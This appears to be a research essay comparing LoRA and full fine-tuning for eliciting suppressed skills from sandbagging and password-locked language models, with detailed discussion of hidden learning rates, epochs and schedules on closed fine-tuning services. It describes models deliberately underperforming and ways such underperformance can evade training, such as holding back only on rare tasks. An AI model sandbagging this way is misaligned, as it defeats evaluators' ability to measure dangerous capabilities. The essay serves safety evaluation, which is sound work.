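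An evaluator could have noticed some of these failures. Random guessing scores about 25% on questions with four options, but after training, the password-locked instruct model averaged 21% with LoRA and 18% with full fine-tuning. It was apparently still avoiding correct answers, which a model can't do reliably unless it can at least partly distinguish them from wrong ones. A lock that imitates a weaker model, like the one on Cedar in Taylor and colleagues' contest, would give an evaluator no such hint.

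The result also conflicts with *The Elicitation Game*, the original study of these locks. A summary by its authors ranks fine-tuning first and describes prefilling and worked examples in the prompt as working "okay". The results most likely differ because of the number of demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred demonstrations to unlock MMLU, and four answer letters carry at most eight bits in total.

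Prefilling does not reliably replace training. It scored below both training methods on the circuit-broken instruct model, and under prompted sandbagging it lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on MMLU by five points. Worked examples in the prompt were just as inconsistent. They lowered Mistral-24B's scores on all three tests, but on Qwen3-32B they beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning on all three, reaching 73% on MMLU. Worked examples take almost no effort to try and any closed model accepts them, while prefilling is possible only if the service lets the user write the start of the model's answer.

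### More demonstrations and missing settings

Niyigaba and colleagues chose the settings for every method on their 400 reserved questions, but their paper doesn't give the adapters' rank or the learning rates, which makes the comparison hard to apply to closed services. If the adapters had rank 4 or covered only the attention matrices, a closed service with a better configuration might do better. If the researchers found an unusually good learning rate by careful tuning, a closed service with a fixed base rate might do worse. The reserved questions also gave them far more data for tuning than the four demonstrations suggest, so an evaluator with only four good answers could not have chosen the settings this way.

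The researchers repeated full fine-tuning with eight and sixteen demonstrations on two of the models. Qwen3-32B's MMLU score rose from 63.55% with four demonstrations to 66.00% with eight and 73.75% with sixteen, and the standard deviation fell from 19.33 to 2.01. Its ARC score rose from 76.95% to 91.80%, with a standard deviation of less than one point. Sixteen demonstrations were apparently enough to prevent the occasional failed run. Mistral-24B gained much less, and its average MMLU score was no higher with sixteen demonstrations than with four.

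There are no matching results for LoRA. The data at four demonstrations are compatible with the adapters either catching up with full fine-tuning at sixteen or falling further behind. Closed services require at least ten examples, so the missing results are the most relevant ones for their users.

Four answer letters are also a poor substitute for the demonstrations an evaluator of dangerous skills would want to use, such as a full solution to a programming problem or a record of a successful hacking attempt. The earlier experiments on locked models often needed only one long answer, but long answers also contain more material unrelated to unlocking the skill. It is still unknown how low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning compare on such data.

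The study reports LoRA results but no full fine-tuning results for its largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. Under prompted sandbagging, LoRA raised the model's score from 16.5% to 74.45% on MMLU, from 14.5% to 57.85% on WMDP and from 6.5% to 80.4% on ARC. These are LoRA's largest gains on any of the four models. An adapter can therefore undo a great deal of suppression in a model of this size, but these results don't show what full fine-tuning would have added.

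### Training a few well-chosen parts

Niyigaba and colleagues' own method trains orders of magnitude fewer parameters than either LoRA or full fine-tuning, but under prompted sandbagging it had a higher average than both on every model and test. This is evidence against the most natural explanation for a weak adapter, which is that it changes too few parameters.

The method works on attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. The researchers ran the model on the same questions with an honest prompt and with a sandbagging prompt, and recorded each head's output. They treated two heads as connected if their outputs varied together strongly across the questions, and sorted the heads into groups with many internal connections. Under the sandbagging prompt, heads lost some of their connections to their own group, and the researchers selected the heads that lost the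 most.

Simply switching off the selected heads raised Mistral-24B's MMLU score from 24% to 53%. To improve on this, the researchers replaced the output z of each selected head with:

z′ = gz + u(v·z)

g is a single trainable number, and u and v are trainable lists as long as z. Both g and u start at zero, so the head is initially off, and training can restore the useful parts of its output. With four demonstrations, this method reached 71.35% on MMLU for Mistral-24B and 70.25% for Qwen3-32B. The standard deviation for Qwen3-32B was 1.33, compared with 19.33 for full fine-tuning.

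The method depended on which heads were trained. When the researchers trained the same number of randomly chosen heads, Mistral-24B reached only 55% on MMLU, about ten points less than with LoRA. On ARC, Qwen3-32B reached 52% with random heads and 89% with selected ones. The method also got the best result of any training method on three of the four locked models, including 51.62% on the password-locked instruct model, whose score LoRA and full fine-tuning had barely changed. To find the heads in the locked models, the researchers used a prefilled answer to approximate honest behaviour, rather than the password.

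An evaluator on a closed service can't use this method, because it requires access to the model's internal activity. But its results change how to interpret an adapter's poor performance. On these tasks, training a few parameters in the right place worked better than training billions throughout the model, so LoRA is unlikely to have done poorly because it had too few trainable parameters.

### How few parameters are enough?

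*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tested how few parameters need to be trained to close the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, and no others, closed up to half of the gap. Training between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands closed 95%.

An S-shaped (logistic) curve describes how the share of the gap closed grows with the number of trained parameters. The first parameters add little, further increases then help a lot, and eventually the gains level off. The pattern held across several task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, and also for reasoning models. The trained parameters were chosen at random, so a better choice might need even fewer, and the researchers describe their numbers as upper bounds.

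A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about three million trainable parameters, roughly a hundred times the few tens of thousands at the upper end of that range. If the result for randomly chosen parameters also holds for adapters, even the lowest rank that a closed service could use would provide more than enough trainable parameters.

The study is good evidence of elicitation because a few thousand parameters can't store much new knowledge, so most of what the trained model knows must already have been in the weights. However, the study started from an ordinary pretrained model that had not yet learned how to respond to the task, rather than one that had learned to respond badly. Part of the improvement may just be answering in the expected format. The remaining 5% of the gap could also contain the hardest problems, which are often the ones that matter in a test for dangerous skills.

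### Reasoning gains from 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with TinyLoRA, a method for making adapters smaller than rank 1 allows. It starts from the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix W and changes only how the matrix's strongest directions combine:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original matrix, and P₁ to Pₙ are small random matrices. All of these stay fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vₙ. If every matrix in the model shares the same v₁ to vₙ, the whole adapter consists of n numbers, and n can be as low as 1.

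Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Training 13 parameters raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, the same as a 26-letter prompt.

The researchers also trained three Qwen models on harder problems and tested them on six sets of math questions. In the table below, the percentages in brackets are shares of the gain from full fine-tuning.

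| Model | Untrained | About 200 parameters | About 100,000 parameters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 45.0 (80%) | 46.9 (93%) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 (87%) | 54.6 (96%) | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 43.7 (29%) | 55.0 (80%) | 59.5 |

The untrained and fully fine-tuned scores come from an earlier study by another group, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gaps. The Math model is the exception to the general pattern. It had the most to gain from training, but even an adapter with 100,000 parameters achieved only four-fifths of that gain. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model scored 40% after full fine-tuning and 30% with the largest of the small adapters.

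Small adapters did much worse with supervised training than with reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, supervised training reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to treat every token of a demonstration as equally important, so it uses capacity on wording and other details that don't affect correctness. Reinforcement learning consistently reinforces only the features that correlate with a high grade, and the rest average out.

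This matters for closed services, which mostly offer supervised training. But according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), an ordinary adapter on Qwen2.5-7B has about 2.5 million trainable parameters at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32. A service that uses standard LoRA at any rank would therefore train more than a million parameters, which is above the range in which supervised training struggled.

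### Elicitation or teaching?

The update is so small that it is hard to see the GSM8K result as teaching. Anyone with the original model and the fixed random matrices can rebuild the trained model from those 26 bytes. The bytes can't contain the rules of arithmetic or a method for solving word problems, so these must come from the original weights. Morris and colleagues likewise theorize that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance towards longer answers, which are known to improve mathematical performance.

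The paper's baselines support this reading. The untrained model scored 76% on GSM8K in the main experiment, but 88.2% in the earlier study whose figures the paper uses for its comparison on harder problems. This 12-point difference probably comes from the prompt or from how the software extracted the answer. Much of the 15-point gain from training 13 parameters may therefore come from correcting the format of the model's answers, which a better prompt could also have done.

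The effect was also weaker outside the Qwen family. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance and barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Fine-tuning can elicit more skill from a model already trained on similar problems, so results on Qwen could make small adapters look more powerful than they would be on a less familiar task.

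A 13-parameter adapter may restrict reinforcement learning to elicitation because it leaves the model so few ways to change. Li and Liu expect a similar effect from strongly penalizing drift from the original model.

Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure the difference. Their excess description length adds up the model's loss on each training example when it first sees it, and subtracts the loss that the finished model would have on the same number of new examples:

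EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on test examples. The result estimates, in bits, how much of what the model learned from the data also helps on new examples.

Suppose a model has a loss of 3 bits on each of the first four examples and 0.5 bits on each of the next 96, and ends with a test loss of 0.5 bits. Its EDL is 12 + 48 − 50 = 10 bits. A second model also starts at 3 bits, but its loss falls steadily to 0.5 over 1,000 examples. Its average loss is 1.75 bits, so its EDL is 1,750 − 500 = 1,250 bits. The two models end up equally good, but the first needed very little information, which suggests that it already had the skill.

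An adapter is close to full when its EDL per trainable parameter approaches the number of bits each parameter can store. Tan and colleagues found that adapters can store two bits or more per parameter. In the second example, 1,250 bits spread over the 2.5 million parameters of a rank-1 adapter is 0.0005 bits per parameter, far below that. *Bits That Count* reports that limits calculated from EDL reliably predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning.

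An evaluator could roughly estimate the EDL of a job on a closed service from the training loss during the first epoch and the final validation loss. The estimate would include whatever the model learned about the answer format and would be very noisy with ten or twenty examples.

### Erased knowledge

The case for small adapters depends on the skill still being in the model. If a developer's unlearning only hid the skill, LoRA should compare with full fine-tuning much as it does for other suppressed skills. If unlearning removed the skill, later training has to teach it again, and an adapter's limited capacity can make it less effective than full fine-tuning.

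There is little evidence on whether low-rank adapters recover suppressed skills less well than full fine-tuning. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that full fine-tuning was not always better than LoRA at restoring private text that models had memorised, and that LoRA restored almost nothing after explicit unlearning. The training data contained none of the missing information, so LoRA's failure after unlearning could mean either that the information was gone or that this training was too weak to recover it.

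Evaluators can check whether the model also improves on facts that the demonstrations don't mention. The model can't learn those facts from the training data, so improvement on them suggests that unlearning had not removed them. If the model improves only on the facts it was shown, the training probably taught it those facts.

### Cases that nobody has compared

None of these experiments used a large closed model. An outsider can't fully fine-tune one, so only its developer could run the matched comparison. Low-rank adapters may work well on large models, since Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance. But they tested this using reinforcement learning on mathematics, with models that are probably far smaller than GPT-4.1. Llama-3.3-70B is the nearest case with real suppression, but it lacks full fine-tuning results.

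The evidence also doesn't cover long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The suppression experiments used multiple-choice questions, and the experiments with small adapters used short mathematical problems. A small difference in accuracy between two training methods can grow over a long task. A model that must make 100 correct decisions in a row succeeds in 37% of attempts if it gets each decision right 99% of the time, but in only 13% if it gets each right 98% of the time. An adapter that loses one point on a multiple-choice test might therefore lose much more on a hacking challenge, though models can often notice and repair their mistakes, which would reduce the effect.

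The suppression in these comparisons was also artificial. Under prompted sandbagging, training only had to make the model disregard an instruction that the evaluator could have deleted. If a model came to underperform during its own training, the underperformance might depend on many layers and be tied to other behaviour. Full fine-tuning could have an advantage there, since it can change every layer freely. It is equally possible that such a model would stop underperforming after a small change to its weights, as Qwen3-32B did when the researchers added random noise.

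## How much can be lost when the training settings are coarse or hidden?

A badly chosen learning rate can reduce performance more than the choice between an adapter and full fine-tuning. In one experiment, a small model scored 20% on mathematics at the best rate and 11% at a tenth of that rate. Too few passes through the demonstrations can also leave a suppressed skill hidden. An evaluator using a closed service can find some of these problems by running the same job with different settings. But results vary by chance from run to run, and every extra run costs money.

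### An unknown base rate

On OpenAI's service, the learning rate of a job is

learning rate = base rate × multiplier

The user chooses the learning-rate multiplier but doesn't know the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 0.00002 and the best rate for the task is 0.0002. An evaluator who tries multipliers from 0.5 to 2 trains at rates from 0.00001 to 0.00004. Reaching the best rate would take a multiplier of 10, so even the highest rate tried is a fifth of the best one.

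Results in *Learning Rate Matters* show how much accuracy could be lost when settings are coarse or hidden. The researchers trained Gemma-3-1B, which has about one billion weights, on 100,000 mathematics examples using adapters of rank 128. The table shows the model's average accuracy on two mathematics tests after training at each learning rate with a batch size of 16. The middle column gives the multiplier that would produce each rate if the base rate were 0.00002.

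| Learning rate | Multiplier in the hypothetical | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000011 | 0.56 | 9.8% |
| 0.00002 | 1 | 11.2% |
| 0.000036 | 1.8 | 13.6% |
| 0.000063 | 3.2 | 15.5% |
| 0.00011 | 5.6 | 18.4% |
| 0.0002 | 10 | 20.0% |
| 0.00036 | 18 | 19.9% |
| 0.00063 | 32 | 18.0% |
| 0.0011 | 56 | 11.7% |
| 0.002 | 100 | 1.5% |

The evaluator's sweep would cover only the first three rows and miss about a third of the score achieved at the best rate. The loss could be larger in an elicitation job, which usually has far fewer examples and so takes fewer steps. It could also be smaller, because unlocking a suppressed skill may require less change to the model than getting better at mathematics problems.

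The evaluator could still learn from the sweep that the best rate is probably higher than any it tried, because accuracy rises from 9.8% to 13.6% across the sweep and is highest at the largest multiplier. If the score had peaked in the middle of the range, the rate at the peak would probably have been close to the best one for that batch size and number of epochs. A flat result is harder to interpret, but if the training loss barely fell at any multiplier, all the rates were probably too low.

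It also helps to find a multiplier that is clearly too high. In the Gemma experiment, training broke down at about ten times the best rate. If training doesn't break down at any permitted multiplier, the evaluator has no upper limit for the best rate.

Tessl's *fine tuning*, a third-party summary of OpenAI's Python library, gives a range of 0.02 to 2 for the multiplier and 1 to 50 for the number of epochs. OpenAI's own API reference doesn't list these limits, so they may be wrong or out of date. If they are right, the evaluator in the example can't reach the best rate.

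A smaller batch would partly make up for this. The best learning rate for the Gemma model was about 0.0011 with a batch size of 128, 0.00063 with 64 and 0.0002 with 16. At a rate of 0.000036, the model scored 9.4% with batches of 128 and 13.6% with batches of 16. More epochs should help too, because optimizers such as Adam move each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. Five times as many steps at a fifth of the rate could therefore change the weights about as much.

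Some services avoid the problem by disclosing the learning rate. Oracle's *Hyperparameters for Fine-Tuning a Model in Generative AI* describes a setting where users enter the rate itself, as a number between 0 and 1. IBM's *Parameters for tuning foundation models* lists starting values for the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs, rank and scaling factor for the open-weight models that IBM hosts. A user who knows these values can compare them with published experiments and change any that look wrong.

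On OpenAI's service, it may be hard to find out after a job which settings it used, even those the user can change. OpenAI states that a job's record includes the batch size, learning-rate multiplier and number of epochs only for supervised jobs. A user who leaves the settings of a preference-training (DPO) job on automatic may therefore be unable to tell which values the service chose. Greenblatt and colleagues found DPO more sensitive to its settings than supervised training, in ways they could not easily predict, and chose its learning rate from three candidates.

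### When an adapter's deficit comes from tuning

An evaluator who gets a poor result from an adapter may blame the adapter when the learning rate is at fault. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (October 2026) describes an experiment where this would have been a mistake. The researchers trained a 400-million-weight language model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They first ran LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0002 and full fine-tuning at 0.00002, following the usual advice to give LoRA a rate about ten times as high. They trained 15 copies with each method and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts.

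Full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%. The difference of 2.06 points (90% confidence interval 1.17 to 2.95) is unlikely to be due to chance. Ten of the fifteen LoRA copies scored lower than the worst fully fine-tuned copy.

The researchers then used separate validation examples to search for a better learning rate for each method. They tried six rates, from an eighth of the original to five times it, and trained five copies at each. Both methods did best at a quarter of their original rates. At the original rates, LoRA had scored 3.4 points below its best validation score, while full fine-tuning had scored only 0.2 points below its best.

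| Learning rate as a share of the original | LoRA, validation accuracy | Full fine-tuning, validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth to one half | 86.3% to 86.9% | 85.9% to 86.8% |
| The original rate | 83.6% | Within the same range |
| Five times the original | 68.0% | 83.2% |

A repeat of the main comparison at the selected rates, with 15 copies per method, gave 84.45% for LoRA and 84.07% for full fine-tuning. LoRA's deficit had disappeared, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from zero to 0.75 points in its favour. LoRA had gained 1.88 points and full fine-tuning had lost 0.56, so about a quarter of the change in the gap came from full fine-tuning's lower score. LoRA's gain was also smaller than the 3.4 points measured in the search.

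In this experiment, LoRA's original learning rate was four times too high, whereas in the hypothetical above the rate is too low. An evaluator therefore needs to try multipliers on both sides of the default. The hidden scaling factor may be one reason the original rate was too high. The experiment used a LoRA variant that divides α by the square root of the rank. With an α of 64 and a rank of 16, this multiplied the adapter's output by 16, compared with 4 under the ordinary formula. A user who couldn't see that choice would have had little reason to expect a lower rate to work better.

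The best learning rate can also depend on the algorithm a service uses. *Learning Rate Matters* compares ordinary LoRA with nine variants that change the adapter's starting values, structure or training. With the rate tuned for each method, all ten scored within 0.84 points of each other on mathematics with a small Qwen model, but two of the variants needed rates about 18 times lower than ordinary LoRA did.

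LoRA and its variants can score very differently when they are all trained at the same learning rate. On the Gemma model with a batch size of 16, a variant called PiSSA scored 16.1% at a rate of 0.00002, five points more than ordinary LoRA. At their best rates, the two scored 20.6% and 20.0%. Of the 64 earlier studies of LoRA variants that the researchers examined, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. The researchers' own experiments compared adapters only with one another, so they can't show whether a tuned adapter would match full fine-tuning.

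The two studies show that poor tuning can account for all of a two-point adapter deficit and can by itself cause a loss of nine points or more. A small gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning at preset rates is therefore little evidence that the adapter is too limited. Poor tuning is a less convincing explanation for the largest gaps, such as those Biderman and colleagues found after training on billions of tokens, because they tuned the rate for each method. The prompt-safety result also comes from one small model. The researchers found gaps of about 2.7 points on a companion model that generates text, but did not search for better rates for that model.

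The gap on that companion model also closed at the original learning rates when each verdict in the training examples was followed by a one-sentence reason. LoRA improved by 4.0 points and finished level with full fine-tuning, which gained less. A meaningless sentence of the same length did not help. An evaluator using a closed service who has only answer letters for a multiple-choice test could similarly add an explanation to each one. That experiment did not test whether this would also help unlock a suppressed skill, but locked models needed far fewer demonstrations when the answers were long.

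### Counting epochs and steps

With few demonstrations, the password-locking experiments used many more epochs than a typical fine-tuning job. When the number of demonstrations, k, was below 256, Greenblatt and colleagues chose among 256/k, 512/k and 1,024/k epochs, so the model processed 256, 512 or 1,024 examples in total, counting repeats. With 16 demonstrations, that meant 16, 32 or 64 epochs. With 256 or more demonstrations, they chose among one, two and four epochs.

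The next table compares these numbers with the defaults and limits of hosted services, for a file of 16 demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues don't list the batch size among their settings, so the table counts optimizer steps for two possible values.

| Setting | Epochs | Steps with a batch size of 1 | Steps with a batch size of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, default | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| IBM, starting value for Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 80 | 10 |
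| OpenAI, automatic value in a sample job | 10 | 160 | 20 |
| Locked models, lowest option | 16 | 256 | 32 |
| Locked models, middle option | 32 | 512 | 64 |
| OpenAI, limit according to Tessl | 50 | 800 | 100 |
| Locked models, highest option | 64 | 1,024 | 128 |

All the defaults are below the lowest option in the locking experiments. An evaluator who started at ten epochs and added one or two at a time, as OpenAI advises, would need at least three increases to reach 16. Jumping directly to 30 or 50 epochs would be a better test.

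The comparison is only approximate because the effect of a step depends on the learning rate. Greenblatt and colleagues trained all the weights with the Lion optimizer at a very low rate, 0.0000015 for code, mathematics and critiques and a tenth of that for multiple-choice questions. A service with a higher rate might achieve as much in fewer epochs. Their results also depend on choosing the number of epochs that gave the highest average test score, and an evaluator with few test questions might not choose as well.

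If a service accepts duplicate examples, the user can get around a limit on epochs by copying the demonstrations. If each of 16 demonstrations appears four times in the file, 16 epochs amount to 64 passes through the original set. The service may choose a larger batch size for the larger file, so it is better to set it by hand.

Copying the demonstrations also spreads out the three checkpoints that OpenAI and Microsoft keep. With 16 copies of each demonstration, the file has 256 lines, and a single three-epoch job saves checkpoints after 256, 512 and 768 examples. The first two would closely match the two shorter training lengths in the locking experiments, and the third would fall between the middle and longest lengths.

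### Schedules that the user cannot see

Many learning-rate schedules begin with a warm-up, in which the rate rises gradually from near zero. They then lower the rate towards the end of training. Greenblatt and colleagues used a linear warm-up.

A hidden warm-up could make a short job almost useless. Suppose a service always raises the learning rate linearly over the first 100 steps. A job with 16 demonstrations, three epochs and a batch size of 8 takes only six steps, so it ends at 6% of the intended rate. The user would see their requested multiplier in the job's record and might conclude that the model had been trained a fair amount. A job of 256 steps would lose much less. A sensible provider would probably scale the warm-up to the length of the job, but the user can't check whether it does.

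If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over 20 epochs, the last two epochs contribute only 1% of the job's total learning rate. The three saved checkpoints would then be nearly the same model, and testing all three would add almost nothing to testing one.

The schedule also means that a model partway through a long job differs from one that has finished a shorter job. After three epochs of a 20-epoch job, the learning rate is still high, whereas a three-epoch job has finished lowering it by then. To compare three epochs with twenty, the evaluator has to run both jobs.

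*Learning Rate Matters* kept the schedule and warm-up fixed in all its experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that tuning them might improve the results further. Its results therefore don't show how much a poor schedule reduces performance.

### Chance differences and the price of a search

Two jobs with the same data and settings can produce models of different quality, because the order of the examples and the adapter's starting weights are random. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites a 2020 study in which this randomness alone produced standard deviations of 6 to 10 points on small text-classification tasks.

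How much scores vary between repeated runs depends partly on the learning rate. In the prompt-safety experiment, LoRA's scores had a standard deviation of 1.99 points at the original rate and 0.65 at the selected one. Three of the fifteen copies trained at the original rate scored 77.7% to 80.7%, below the average of 82.6%. A poor rate lowers the average and makes a single run less reliable. An evaluator who sees large differences between repeated jobs has reason to try another multiplier, usually a lower one.

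Chance also makes it hard to compare settings. If single runs have a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points. With only one run at each multiplier, the worse multiplier could easily score higher. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites a 2021 simulation in which comparisons based on one run per method missed about three in four real improvements and reported a false one about one time in ten.

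Choosing the highest score introduces a further error, because that score is usually inflated by luck. The prompt-safety researchers first searched for LoRA's learning rate on their test set and saw gains of 1.04 to 1.34 points. They calculated that picking the best rate on those questions could have produced a gain of 1.03 points by itself, and moved the search to separate examples. An evaluator who wants the strongest version of a model should still pick the best copy, but then measure it on questions not used to choose it.

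On Microsoft's service, a fixed seed should usually reproduce a run, so an evaluator who wants to measure variation between runs has to change the seed each time.

Testing five multipliers and three epoch counts, with five runs of each combination, takes 75 jobs. Experiments designed with closed services in mind rarely need that many, but research on open weights often uses more. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues performed around 4,000 training runs, which took about 4,000 processor-hours.

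Whether 75 jobs are affordable depends mostly on the length of the demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations of 500 tokens each, one run at each of the three options of 16, 32 and 64 epochs processes 896,000 tokens in total, and the full search processes about 22 million. At a hypothetical price of $25 per million tokens, the search would cost $560. If each demonstration were instead a 50,000-token record of a hacking attempt, it would cost $56,000. Microsoft pauses reinforcement fine-tuning jobs when their cost reaches $5,000, so 75 jobs that each reached that limit would cost $375,000. The evaluator also has to run the capability test on every trained model, which may cost more than the training.

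An evaluator could run fewer jobs by varying the learning rate first. *Learning Rate Matters* recommends fixing the batch size at a small or medium value and tuning the rate, because the rate matters much more. The Gemma model scored at most 11.2% at any of three batch sizes with the rate fixed at 0.00002, but reached 20.0% to 20.5% at all three when the rate was tuned. The evaluator could start with one job at each of five widely spaced learning-rate multipliers, using a large number of epochs, and use the remaining jobs for repeated runs near the best one. This would take perhaps 15 jobs instead of 75, but it could miss a combination that works only with fewer epochs.

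### A test of commercial services in 2024

In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested what commercial fine-tuning services could achieve with mostly default settings. They trained three OpenAI models and two Google Gemini models on short questions and answers, using a batch size of 1, the default learning rate and up to 30 epochs. They reported the best result across the epoch counts they tried.

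The questions covered four kinds of material. Two were new to the models: news from September 2024, after the models' training data ended, and facts about 25 invented people. The other two replaced information the models might already know with recent changes to medical guidelines and made-up new names for functions in a programming library. Wu and colleagues tested each model on the training questions and on changed versions of them. They reworded the questions about news and people, described a patient in the medical questions, and asked for a line of code that used the new name in the programming questions.

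| Material and test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, training questions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 6% |
| News, reworded | 98% | 66% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Invented people, training questions | 100% | 99% | 91% | 4% | 5% |
| Invented people, reworded | 89% | 35% | 19% | 2% | 1% |
| Medicine, training questions | 96% | 60% | 72% | 16% | 26% |
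| Medicine, patient descriptions | 54% | 36% | 30% | 16% | 22% |
| Programming, training questions | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Programming, writing code | 18% | 6% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

The five models averaged 37% on the changed questions for new facts and 19% for updated ones. Results differed greatly between the two services, and the OpenAI models alone averaged about 60% and 25%, respectively.

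The low scores are weak evidence of how well these services would recover a suppressed skill, because the experiment measures how well they teach a model new facts and whether the model can use those facts in a new context. The weight of an invented person, for example, couldn't be elicited from a model before training because the model didn't have that information. Wu and colleagues also removed news questions that GPT-4o could already answer.

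The Gemini results are more relevant to elicitation. After 30 epochs on 150 questions with a batch size of 1, or 4,500 steps, a model still could not repeat more than 5% of the answers it had trained on. Even a very small adapter can store 150 short facts, so capacity is an unlikely explanation. The models mostly kept replying that they knew of no such person. Wu and colleagues suggest that the service's training was too weak to overcome the earlier training behind these refusals. If so, it might also be too weak to stop a model from underperforming.

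Google's service let users choose the adapter size, but Wu and colleagues left it at the default. Training for more epochs didn't help, and they don't establish which setting was responsible. An evaluator could easily detect such a failure by testing the trained model on the questions it was trained on. If it can't answer them, fine-tuning has hardly changed it.

The OpenAI models memorised most training questions within 10 to 20 epochs, but their scores on the changed questions kept improving up to 30 epochs, so an evaluator who stopped as soon as the model had learned its demonstrations would have stopped too early. On the medical questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o had still not fully learned the training answers after as many as 20 epochs.

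Oddly, GPT-4o mini also did much better than the larger GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models memorise new information more easily through fine-tuning. OpenAI's default learning rate may instead have suited the smaller model better, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the rates. All these results date from 2024, and both companies may have changed their services since.

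### The case for the provider's defaults

Hidden settings may still be good, because a provider knows the rank, scaling factor, layers and schedule of its adapters and can choose a base learning rate that suits them. It can also run far more experiments on its own model than an outsider could pay for. OpenAI's sample job automatically received ten epochs, which is a reasonable amount of training for a small file.

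FineTuneBench offers some support for this view. Wu and colleagues tried other learning rates and batch sizes in small experiments and found either no improvement or slightly worse results, so they saw no sign that OpenAI's defaults were far from the best values. However, they didn't publish these trials in detail, and tuning might have mattered more for eliciting an existing skill.

A provider also doesn't have to be very precise if many learning rates work almost equally well. In the Gemma experiment with a batch size of 16, all rates from 0.00011 to 0.00063, a nearly sixfold range, reached at least 90% of the best score. In the prompt-safety experiment, LoRA's validation score varied by less than a point across a fourfold range. If the range of good rates is that wide, a handful of multipliers spaced a factor of three apart will almost certainly include one, as long as the service allows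 a wide enough range of multipliers.

The range of good learning rates is sometimes narrower. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that LoRA on Llama 2 7B reached an average accuracy of 77.6% at a rate of about 0.0002. Accuracy fell to 66.2% at 0.00005 and to 61.1% at 0.0005, which is only two and a half times the best rate. If the available multipliers are a factor of three apart, the nearest one could be off by a factor of 1.7, which might lower accuracy by several points on a curve this steep. Spacing them a factor of two apart would reduce the largest error to a factor of 1.4.

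*One Rate Is Not Enough* proposes a method that adjusts the learning rate separately for different parts of an adapter, so the researchers had an interest in showing that ordinary LoRA is sensitive to the learning rate. Scores with their method varied by 7.7 points over the same range of rates, compared with 16.5 for ordinary LoRA. If a provider used a method like this, coarse control over the rate would matter less, but again the user wouldn't know the provider was using it.

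Published defaults are mixed evidence of how well providers choose settings. IBM suggests a learning rate of 0.00001 for adapters on Llama 3.1 8B. O'Neill and colleagues found that a rate of about 0.001 worked well on a range of models, including one of the same family and size. IBM's adapters have a larger scaling factor, which should lower the best rate somewhat, but probably not a hundredfold. IBM presents its values as starting points and lets users change them.

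Providers also choose defaults to suit what they consider a typical job, which probably isn't elicitation. Greenblatt and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher to unlock code and mathematics than to unlock multiple-choice questions, on models of about the same size. A default based on dataset size would not account for this difference between tasks.

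## What may an evaluator conclude when training through a closed API reveals nothing?

A low score after fine-tuning is evidence that a model lacks a skill only if the same training would have raised the score of a model that had it. An evaluator cannot check this directly through a closed fine-tuning API. They can estimate whether the training would work by running the same procedure on an open-weight model with a deliberately hidden skill, but the result only partly applies to the closed model.

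### The premises of a negative finding

Suppose an evaluator reports that they trained a model, that its score stayed low, and that it therefore lacks the skill. The conclusion depends on four premises:

- The demonstrations were good. They showed the right skill at a high enough level, in a form the model could imitate.
- The training was sufficient to change how the model behaves.
- The method works on the kind of suppression the model might have.
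- The tuned model matches the model whose safety is in question.

If any of these is false, the score could stay low even though the skill is there.

Redwood Research's 2025 essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines several ways the premises can fail. Demonstrations may be correct but unsuitable, because a model's best strategy may not be a human one. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. Training such an agent to work like a careful human expert could make it worse. Demonstrations may also leave out the task on which a model holds back. If an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, the training may not stop a model from holding back on only one of the test tasks.

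Testing the model on the examples it was trained on can show that the training was too weak, but it won't catch rare underperformance. A model that holds back on one problem in a hundred has an average loss almost as low as that of a model that never does, so training does little to remove the habit.

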